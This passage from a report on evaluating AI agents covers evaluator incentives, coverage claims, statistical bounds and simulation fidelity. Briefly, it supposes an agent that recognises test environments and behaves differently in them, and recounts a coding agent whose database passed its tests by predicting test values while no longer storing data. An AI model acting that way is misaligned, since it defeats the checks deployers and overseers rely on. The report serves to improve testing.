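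Random assignment is harder to copy because it requires an authority that developers can't refuse and a pool of competent evaluators. A Gujarat auditor needs only about a day per visit, while an evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to learn a lot about each client. Re-checking a result requires the same version of the agent, which may no longer exist a month later unless somebody has kept it. Accurate reports may also change little if no one acts on them, as the behaviour of the less polluting plants suggests.

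### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors still paying S&P.

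*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it tended to rate a given bond higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which was worth roughly $51,000 a year in interest to an issuer at 1974 prices. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

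The higher ratings may have been partly deserved. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same switch and reports that once issuers were paying, the agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they pay. Both findings can be true, since an agency can learn more about its clients and also rate them more leniently.

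Published ratings can be inflated even when the raters are unbiased, if the issuer chooses which ratings to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model an issuer who sees each agency's rating privately and discloses only the best. Agencies nearly agree on simple bonds, so the issuer gains little by choosing, but they differ more on complicated bonds, where choosing the best rating inflates the result. Testing several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score inflates results in the same way.

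An agent's developer could shop among vendors in the same way. Say the refund agent handles 90% of cases correctly and the shop wants at least 92%. If each vendor's test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, any one vendor will report 92% or better about 25% of the time. A developer who tries five vendors will get at least one such report about 77% of the time. With an error of only 1 point, those chances fall to about 2% and 11%.

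In the model, adding more credit rating agencies makes the bias in ratings worse because the issuer can choose from more ratings. The bias would shrink if investors paid instead, but each investor would rather wait for another to buy the rating, and the ratings market could collapse. A hundred shops that use the same refund agent would also each prefer to wait for another to pay for a test, unless they bought one together.

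In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model credit rating agencies that deliberately inflate ratings to win business. In their model, agencies do this more for large or repeat clients, and more in boom times, when many investors take ratings at face value. They recommend that issuers pay before they know the rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Because an issuer could still hide a bad rating, they also recommend that every rating be made public. Finally, they recommend that regulators oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into the work.

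Evidence on competition between credit rating agencies is mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and predicted default less accurately as a third agency, Fitch, grew. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) adjusts for this and finds no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

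Shopping for a favorable result is probably a bigger danger with agents than with bonds. Tests are cheap to repeat, vendors' environments differ widely, and a few developers supply most of the vendors' revenue. A developer can also change the agent slightly after a failure and say that the bad report concerned an old version. Bankers could do something similar by adjusting a bond's structure and asking for a new rating. A deployer that asks for every test report should therefore also ask for the reports on earlier versions and a list of what changed between versions.

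### Garages that compete for drivers

Some US states test cars' exhaust emissions at government facilities, but most leave the testing to private garages. The driver chooses and pays the garage, and usually wants the car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examines whether garages with more competitors are more lenient.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* analyzed 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The link between competition and pass rates may not be causal, since garages may cluster where cars are in better condition. Still, the figures on lost customers show that a strict garage risks losing business.

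Lenient testing is a worse problem where garages can't compete on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer customers. AI vendors set their own prices, but that gives little protection against leniency. Gujarat's auditors also competed on price, and they ended up charging too little to cover the measurements.

The lesson applies to any test that a developer buys to be allowed to sell its product. If a law required a certificate and let developers choose among many certifiers, the certifiers would be in much the same position as the garages. Competition is less dangerous when a deployer tests an agent for its own information, because the deployer has no use for a lenient result, though competition may still reward a polished report over a thorough one.

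Regulators of garages can spot an unusual pass rate because each garage carries out thousands of tests. If an evaluator assesses 30 agents a year and should pass 70% of them, its actual pass rate will often be 8 points higher or lower by chance. A lenient evaluator with a pass rate of 80% would look normal, so a regulator would learn more from re-marking some of its transcripts.

### Testing security software without the seller's consent

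A tester can also refuse to depend on the seller. NSS Labs, a commercial testing company, tried this with Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on computers. The attempt led to more than two years of litigation.

CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test Falcon privately, but dropped the deal over the quality of the tests, which had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then got a copy of Falcon through a reseller and tested it publicly (Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* gives this history). In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication and lost (The Register, *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab*, 2017). NSS Labs published the results that week.

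In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, another security company and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. It accused them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. CrowdStrike, Symantec and AMTSO denied the accusation. The dispute was partly about licences. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs' chief executive criticised CrowdStrike and other vendors for licence terms that barred customers from testing products without the vendor's permission.

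The other part concerned AMTSO's testing protocol. A lab that follows it must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before a test, so that vendors can point out flaws in the design. NSS Labs argued that this amounted to giving vendors the answers in advance (TechTarget).

NSS Labs lost much of its moral advantage in May 2019, when it settled with CrowdStrike, admitted that its 2017 Falcon test results were inaccurate and apologised. According to TechTarget, the settlement included a formal corrective statement. NSS Labs announced in December 2019 that it was dropping the antitrust suit, and it closed the following year.

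CrowdStrike had a commercial reason to block the test and was also right that the test had problems. A tester that takes no money from the seller can still configure the product badly, and the seller may be the only one who notices. This is easier to resolve with agents, because an evaluator can let the developer check for mistakes without revealing the tasks in advance. It can show the developer the agent's setup before the test, then hand over transcripts of the failures afterwards so the developer can try to reproduce them. The evaluator also needs a legal right to test and publish, so a deployer should read its licence for the agent before hiring one.

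### Tests of something other than the product in use

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The refurbished outer wall contained foam insulation from Celotex. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, describes how Celotex got the insulation through a fire test.

A full-scale wall containing Celotex's insulation failed a fire test in early 2014. For a second test in May, the company added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment ran the test, and its report didn't mention the boards. Celotex then used the pass to market the insulation for tall buildings. The Inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found the Building Research Establishment complicit in it.

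Even an honest report would not have covered Grenfell Tower, because the tested wall had cement-fibre outer panels and the tower had aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely. A reader could have found this mismatch by comparing the two specifications, but could not have learned about the hidden boards from the report.

This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A developer could submit an agent with extra instructions, a stronger model or fewer permissions than the one it sells. Even an honest developer's product may soon differ from what the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Checking an agent's configuration is cheaper than taking a wall apart. The evaluator can list the model version, instructions, tools and permissions in the report, and the deployer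 can compare them with its own. If the developer hosts the model and can change it under the same name, the deployer will also need a promise that it will be told of changes, and some tests it can repeat.

A manufacturer can cheat a test even when the tester has the right product, as Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars contained software that detected when a test was under way and turned on the pollution controls. On the road, cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Competition may have encouraged this kind of cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more such cheating.

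An agent that has learned to recognise test environments could behave differently in them, even if nobody programmed it to. Investigators exposed Volkswagen's test-cheating software by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could compare the agent's behaviour in the test with a sample of its real refunds.

### When the payer also pays for the accident

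The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by car insurers, crash-tests cars in the United States. Insurers lose money when people get hurt, so they have little reason to want a dangerous car to pass. The institute buys most of its test cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one.

The institute has also made its tests harder. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and the scores improved. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Several manufacturers had improved mainly the side that the institute was testing.

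The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can check its crash-test ratings against real accidents. In a 2011 study, its researchers found that drivers of cars with the top side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. The comparison wasn't randomised, and safer drivers may buy safer cars, but few evaluators of AI agents have similar evidence from real use.

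However, a payer that bears the losses may still want a lenient test if a pass is worth enough to it. US life insurers invest heavily in bonds, and regulators make them hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. An insurer can buy a private letter rating, which the agency discloses only to whoever pays for it, and regulators accept these ratings as they do public ones. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that after regulators proposed a stricter capital formula in 2017, the insurers that stood to lose most from it increased their use of private ratings most. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025.

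Later defaults suggest that the private ratings were too high by about one notch, or step on the rating scale, and by three notches among the safer "investment grade" bonds. The insurers would bear the losses from those defaults, but a higher rating immediately reduced the capital they had to hold. The size of the inflation is disputed. The Royal Gazette reports that the insurance regulators' association once compared 109 private ratings with its own staff's and found them three notches higher on average, then retracted the study after the industry objected. KBRA's *Private Credit* questions the evidence in a similar study from Columbia Business School, though KBRA is a rating agency with an interest in the answer.

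The payer's incentives therefore depend on what else it gets from a pass. A shop that tests its refund agent to avoid losing money is in roughly the position of a car insurer. If a law or a large client required the shop to hold a certificate, it would be closer to the life insurers and might prefer the evaluator most likely to grant one.

Insurers could also pay for tests of AI agents, but an insurer has no reason to care how good the tests are unless it covers the losses agents cause. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests. Losses from AI agents are also harder to trace than losses from car crashes, because a crash leaves a wreck and leads to a claim, while most refunds that an agent overpays go unreported.

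### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

Economists' models support more reforms than anyone has tried. In Wang and Xu's (2015) model, rating agencies compete for issuers' fees, but all of them report truthfully if a third party pays them instead. That result depends on the model's assumptions. Of the cases here, researchers tested third-party payment experimentally only in Gujarat, where they made several other changes at the same time.

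| Arrangement | Support | Main difficulty with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks, with a later accuracy bonus | A randomised experiment on 473 plants (Duflo and colleagues) | Needs an authority over developers and a preserved copy of the agent |
| Users of the result pay for it | S&P's ratings rose when issuers began paying (Jiang and colleagues), but private ratings that investors bought were inflated too (Drexler and Polacek) | Fails if the user profits from a pass; users may wait for others to pay |
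| Fewer testers competing for the same clients | Pass rates in 28 million car inspections (Bennett et al.); mixed results for bonds | There may be too few good evaluators already |
| Disclosure of every test | Models of ratings shopping (Skreta and Veldkamp; Bolton and colleagues) | Developers can dismiss failures as belonging to old versions |
| Payment before the result is known | A model (Bolton and colleagues) | Leaves the client free to shop, and may reduce effort |
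| Payment by a third party, with no other change | A model (Wang and Xu) | Without re-checks, evaluators could take the money and do little |
| Insurers pay for tests | Crash testing, which has no experiment behind it | Insurers may exclude the losses or be unable to trace them |

An ordinary deployer, such as a shop, could adopt much of the Gujarat package. A shop that chooses and pays its own evaluator already keeps the developer from doing either, even without random assignment. It can add the package's re-checks and reward for accuracy by sending a random share of the transcripts to a second evaluator and basing part of the first evaluator's fee on how well their marks agree. The experiment doesn't prove that these two measures would work without the rest of the package, but they cost little, and a shop could start with its next test.

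## How to read a claim about coverage

A shop that chooses and pays its own evaluator still has to judge the evaluator's report. Coverage is the share of a stated set of situations that the tests exercise. A report may describe the tests as comprehensive or include a count of thousands of scenarios, but the description doesn't measure that share, and the count gives at most its numerator.

Janus, a vendor that simulates customers for conversational agents, promises thousands of artificial users "to cover every possible edge case." In the same pitch, it estimates that real users trigger millions of scenarios. If both numbers are right, each artificial user has to represent hundreds of scenarios. Checking whether they cover every edge case would require a complete list of edge cases, which nobody could write.

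A claim about the refund agent that the shop could check might look like this:

> From 3 to 7 November we ran version 4.2 of the refund agent on 400 different scenarios, five times each, with the instructions and permissions it has in the shop. The shop's finance team listed 40 kinds of refund from a year of customer messages. Our scenarios include 36 of them. The other four involve foreign currencies, which our copy of the payment system can't handle. We found no errors in 1,988 runs. The other 12 runs stopped when the payment system timed out.

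The shop can compare the version number with that of the agent it uses, and decide whether the missing foreign currencies matter to it. It can also ask why the 12 unfinished runs timed out. If the agent caused the time-outs by calling the refund function repeatedly, the failure rate is 0.6% rather than zero. It also matters who wrote the list, because a vendor that writes both the list and the tests can reach 100% by listing only what it tests.

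### Three claims from 2026

Plurai simulates a deployer's tools and policies and, according to Nexithon Technologies, runs "thousands of realistic and adversarial users" against the simulation. The number of users doesn't measure how many different situations are tested, because a thousand users could all ask for the same refund in different words.

Plurai's method is better evidence of coverage than its numbers. According to AI Founders' *Plurai Wants Your Agent to Crash in Simulation First* (2026), the company graphs the paths an agent can take through the tools and policies, then generates tests from the graph. Plurai's founders published an open-source version of the idea, IntellAgent, in January 2025. Its graph records which policies interact, and how likely and difficult each combination is. A graph like this provides the total needed to calculate coverage. If the shop has 25 refund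 rules, they form 300 pairs, and Plurai could report how many of those its simulated customers triggered.

Plurai instead advertises that its design partners, the early customers who try out a product, cut the failures reaching real users by 82%. AI Founders points out that Plurai names none of these partners, and the size of the reduction depends as much on how bad things were before as on how thorough the tests are. The graph also contains only what the deployer wrote down, so if the shop's staff have an unwritten habit of waiving the 30-day limit for regular customers, no test will include it.

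*Digital Twin AI Validation* (2026), from the cyber range vendor CybExer, argues that only a mirrored copy of a firm's systems reveals how an AI system "will truly behave under real-world conditions." It offers no comparison between mirrored and ordinary tests to support this. Unlike most marketing, it does name two lists drawn up by outsiders. These are the security group OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, with 16 tactics and more than 80 techniques. CybExer doesn't state how much of either list it covers, so a buyer should ask. For ATLAS, the buyer should ask how many techniques are covered rather than how many tactics, because a range that tried one technique from each tactic would cover all the tactics but at most 20% of the techniques.

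The Next Web reports that Patronus AI wants to simulate the entire digital world, though its replicas so far cover software engineering and finance. Simulating everything is an ambition more than a claim about coverage, so a hospital that wants to test a booking agent needs to know what Patronus can simulate now.

### Where "half of enterprises" comes from

Vendors also cite figures about how often other people's tests fail. Plurai cites VentureBeat's finding that half of enterprises had launched something that passed its tests and then failed customers. Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reprints the start of the original article, which VentureBeat published on 23 July and based on 157 enterprises. A reposted account, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, adds that the respondents answered in June, worked at companies with at least 100 employees and were self-selected.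 A random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The error in a self-selected sample could be larger by an unknown amount.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that VentureBeat's August survey of 140 people put the figure at 61%. Failures may have become more common, but the 61% is a share of respondents whose organisations test before launch, and the "half" may be a share of everyone. In the same survey, the choice of group changes another result by nine points. Respondents who already let some changes go live without human review, or are building towards it, make up 56% of those whose organisations deploy agents but 47% of all 140.

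### How the denominator changes the claim

The shop's evaluator tested 36 of 40 kinds of refund, or 90%. Suppose the four untested kinds, all in foreign currency, make up 1% of refunds but account for 30% of the money lost to refund mistakes. The tests then cover 99% of refunds and 70% of losses. All three percentages are correct, but a vendor will naturally prefer to quote the 99%.

The choice matters even more when a vendor counts combinations. If the vendor describes each refund by ten settings, such as the payment method, the age of the order and the condition of the item, and each setting has four possible values, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, complete combinations. Software testers often count pairs of values instead, such as a gift card together with a damaged item. Ten settings form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each scenario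 contains 45 of them, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 scenarios, and 30 well-chosen ones are enough.

| What the vendor counts | Total | Most that 30 scenarios can cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 100% |
| Groups of three | 7,680 | 47% |
| Groups of four | 53,760 | 12% |
| Complete combinations | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

With those 30 scenarios, the vendor could truthfully advertise "100% pairwise coverage". But suppose the agent fails only when the customer paid partly by gift card, the order was over $100 and the item arrived damaged. The 30 scenarios miss at least half of all such three-setting combinations. Five hundred scenarios with randomly combined settings would include this one with a probability above 99.9%.

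Pairwise testing has a decent record in conventional software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value triggered about 40% of failures, a pair of values triggered another 30%, and three or fewer values triggered almost 90% in total. Agents are probably harder to test this way. They react to a customer's wording and to earlier messages, which ten settings can't fully describe, and they may handle a combination correctly once and fail on it the next time.

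Still, this kind of coverage is easy to check. The buyer can calculate it from the test set alone, without running the agent. The US standards institute NIST has published measures that work for any set of tests, including those not designed with combinations in mind. The vendor only has to supply a spreadsheet with one row per scenario, showing the value of each setting.

### What a clean result rules out

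Coverage describes which situations the tests include. How much a clean result proves about the agent's failure rate depends on the number of runs. If an agent fails at rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

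After 500 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At the shop's 20,000 refunds a month, that would be 120 mistakes a month. If one of the 500 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.95%.

The rule assumes that the test detects every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. A buyer can check for missed failures with a seeded fault, a known defect put into the agent on purpose. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the shop's real mix of refunds. Runs are not independent when a vendor repeats a few scenarios many times.

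Suppose a vendor runs 100 scenarios 100 times each without a failure. If all 10,000 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.03%. But runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Their correlation, *r*, is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if a scenario always gives the same result. The effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 50.5 and the 10,000 runs count as about 198 independent ones. The bound is then about 1.5%, or up to 300 mistakes a month for the shop instead of six.

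| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Using ten times as many scenarios lowers the bound by almost nine-tenths, while using the same number of extra runs to repeat existing scenarios barely lowers it. Vendors like repeats because new scenarios cost extra to write. The shop's own evaluator ran 400 scenarios five times each, which is equivalent to about 660 independent runs. Its bound is about 0.45%, or 90 mistakes a month, but only for the kinds of refund it tested.

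The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a test with no failures can't confirm it because every run has the same result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation on other tests, running most models 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty. Those values would put the bound for the 10,000 runs between 0.9% and 2.3%. Newer agents may have a different correlation from the older models tested, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5. The formula is also only an approximation when failures are very rare. But the correlation would have to be tiny for 100 scenarios to support a bound of 0.03%.

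Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same advice from the formula for the standard error of an average score. For a fixed total number of runs, it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each.

Repeated runs can still reveal intermittent failures. If the agent mishandles a certain order one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the problem, and it takes 22 runs to raise that chance to 90%.

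### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much can be learned from repeating questions. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. They then calculated how often a single answer was right, and how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

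The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure of consistent success. It also separated models that looked similar on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistent success.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real scores were higher because a model that misses a question once tends to miss it again. Among the top 12 models, though, missing a question only weakly predicted missing its close variants, with a correlation between 0.09 and 0.20. So testing a slightly altered scenario adds much more information than repeating the same one. If those correlations held for refunds, 100 scenarios with 100 variants each would count as roughly 480 to 1,010 independent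 runs, compared with 198 for plain repeats.

They may not hold for agents, because these questions require one answer and no tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. But the gap also appears in agents. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents on tasks such as airline customer service, found that all the models it tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than they solved every time.

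The score a buyer needs depends on the job. How many wrong refunds the shop makes each month depends on the single-try rate, because each customer's request gets one attempt. The stricter score matters more when an agent has to get a long series of steps right, or when one mistake would be a disaster. If a vendor reports the best of several attempts, that score doesn't measure what either kind of buyer needs to know.

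### Versions and missing runs

Vendors often want to show that a new configuration of an agent, perhaps with different instructions, beats an old one, but a single run of each is poor evidence. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between configurations rather than chance. If real differences account for 20% of the variation in single runs, they account for 56% when each score is an average of five runs and 80% when it is an average of 16.

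Leaving out runs can change a vendor's score as much as a new version can. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure, and report that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.0% this way but would score 67.4% if its refusals counted as correct. Either choice is defensible as long as the reader knows which one the vendor made.

The report should also include failed tests that led to a repair. An agent with a failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure. If the vendor conducts ten 500-run tests with fresh scenarios and the repairs achieve nothing, there is about a 40% chance that the agent gets through at least one test without a failure.

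### Situations nobody listed

All of these calculations apply only to situations that somebody thought to list, and running more tests doesn't cover the others. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new program calculated the answer each time. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what users put into it, or tested it with values that a program couldn't predict.

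A few values from real users would have helped, but more tests of the same kind would not have. The shop can likewise draw scenarios from its customer messages, as its finance team did when it listed the 40 kinds of refund. It can also ask the people who handle complaints what surprised them last year.

The finance team can also estimate how much the list still lacks. The share of future cases that will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases examined. This rule comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with the idea. If the team reads 1,000 messages and 12 kinds of refund appear just once, about 1.2% of future refunds will be of a kind it hasn't seen. At 20,000 refunds a month, that is about 240. The estimate assumes that next year's customers resemble last year's, so it doesn't hold when a fraudster invents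 a new trick or the shop starts selling something new.

### What a vendor can reveal without spoiling the test

Vendors have good reasons not to publish their scenarios. A developer could train its agent on them, and a high score would then mean little. CybExer warns buyers against fixed scripts that a model can learn to pass. Competitors could also copy published scenarios. At $1,000 each, which is within the usual range for tasks, 400 scenarios cost $400,000. Publishing some cyber-range tasks would also give readers instructions for breaking into real systems.

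These reasons justify withholding the scenarios themselves, but not the number of scenarios, who drew up the list, the version of the agent or the runs left out. The statement about the refund agent includes all of that and would not help anyone cheat. Kelly and colleagues show how much a tester can disclose. They publish the number of questions in each of 20 categories and explain how they cut 315 groups of questions to 136, dropping 64 because too few people could solve them and 115 after a quality check. They released 112 questions and kept the other 432 as a private holdout.

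A list of categories can help developers prepare in ways that benefit the shop. For example, a developer might read "gift-card orders" on the list and make its agent better at gift-card orders in general. A vendor might object to giving developers this help, but the harm comes when an agent learns the answers to particular scenarios, which the list doesn't contain.

The shop can also check the quality of the hidden scenarios by sampling them under a confidentiality agreement. Its finance staff could read 20 scenarios at the vendor's office, provided that they draw the 20 at random themselves. If a tenth of the library consists of duplicates or of refunds that could never happen, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of these.

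## How to check that the simulation behaves like the real system

A test can include every kind of refund on the shop's list and still mislead the shop if the simulated payment system responds differently from the real one. Fidelity is how closely the simulation's behaviour and results match those of the real system. A simulation can match well in some respects and badly in others, so a single figure such as Arga Labs' "100% fidelity" means little. A buyer learns more by comparing each part of the simulation with the real system separately.

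### Six parts to compare

| Part | How to compare it | A mismatch that could hide a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Send the same requests to both systems | The copy accepts refunds without a reason code |
| Stored state | Compare the copied records with a sample of real ones | No copied order has already had a partial refund |
| Permissions | Try forbidden actions from the agent's account | The copy blocks access to other customers' card details, but the real system allows it |
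| Timing and errors | Compare delays, time-outs and limits on requests | The copy always replies at once |
| Other users | Have people do some of the tasks | Simulated customers give their order number without being asked |
| The agent's configuration | Compare model version, instructions, tools and settings | The evaluator tested the agent with a stricter set of instructions |

The shop can compare the copy's interface with the real one without touching live payments, because its logs contain last month's requests and the real system's replies. The evaluator loads the copy with the records as they stood before each request, replays the requests and counts the replies that differ. A difference in wording may be harmless, but a copy that approves a refund the real system refused is useless for testing that refund rule. The logs mostly contain requests from employees, so the evaluator should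 add some that an agent might make but no employee would, such as asking for a refund of $0 or sending the same request four times.

Time-outs are important to simulate because the real payment system may issue a refund but lose the connection before confirming it. An agent that sees an error and tries again could then refund the customer twice. Tests in a simulation that never times out won't reveal this problem.

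### Copies go out of date

A simulation that was accurate in January may be wrong by June because the real system has changed. Salesforce, for example, has three major releases a year. A payment company might start requiring a reason code for each refund, or allow fewer requests per minute. Engineers call the growing mismatch drift. The shop adds to this drift whenever it changes its refund policy or gives the agent a new permission.

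An outdated copy still runs, so drift is easy to miss. The agent's score stays the same because the copy hasn't changed, and a steady score makes the test look reliable. If the original changes in a way that matters to the agent four times a year on average, at random times, the chance that a six-month-old copy still matches it is e^−2, or about 14%.

Vendors save money by not updating their replicas when the real products change. If upkeep costs a fifth of the purchase price each year, a $300,000 replica of a complex product costs $60,000 a year to maintain, and replicas of 300 simple websites, at $20,000 each, cost $1.2 million a year. A vendor that sold a replica for a one-time payment earns nothing more by maintaining it. A subscription gives the vendor a reason to maintain it, but only if customers would notice that the replica no longer matched the real product and leave.

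A vendor can have good reasons to keep an outdated copy of an application. A benchmark needs a frozen copy so that scores from different months are comparable, and a developer can train a model on a slightly outdated Slack without much harm. A deployer, however, needs the version its agent will actually use. The vendor can keep both a frozen copy and a current one, and can check for drift cheaply by sending the same few hundred harmless requests to the copy and the original every week. A buyer should ask when the vendor last ran this check and what had changed.

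### Simulated customers and real people

In many tests of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. Two studies from 2026 used people instead and kept the tasks, the agent and the automatic grader the same. Both used τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles airline or retail requests and must leave a database in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and also had 31 models play the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

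The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. People also complained more when things went wrong. More capable models did not reliably play the customer more realistically.

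*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-4o, on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed between 67.0% and 75.9% of the tasks depending on that model, so a vendor could raise an agent's score by almost nine percentage points without changing the agent.

They then chose 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. With simulated customers, the agent's success rate at these levels ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, for an average of 50%. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. The averages differed by only about five points, but the differences at some levels were much larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed 60% of the time with simulated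 customers.

The gaps were also larger for some groups of customers than for others. For white speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was 50.6%, almost the same as the simulated average. Even so, the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 points at a given level of difficulty. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the average gap was 20.3 points. Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found no statistically significant differences in success between countries.

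These figures need some caution because each level had only three tasks, and a task that failed five times out of five will often do a little better on the next attempt just by chance. The participants in both studies were also acting out written instructions, which they can forget or misread, whereas real customers know what they want. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Real customers make other mistakes, such as quoting the wrong order number, so the use of written instructions may explain only part of the gap.

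Lu and colleagues avoided the problem in a 2025 study by using real shopping sessions. According to Seshadri and colleagues, the study compared the steps simulated shoppers took with those of real online customers and found substantial differences.

Better instructions may not make the simulated customer behave like a real one. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking it to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the groups it had represented worst. But Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one model based on their findings, and although some of its habits became more human, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

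Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, the shop needs about 160 conversations with people and as many with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so 160 conversations would take people about 25 hours in total, which the shop could afford to pay for. It should recruit people who write the way its customers do.

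### A paired test of 200 tasks

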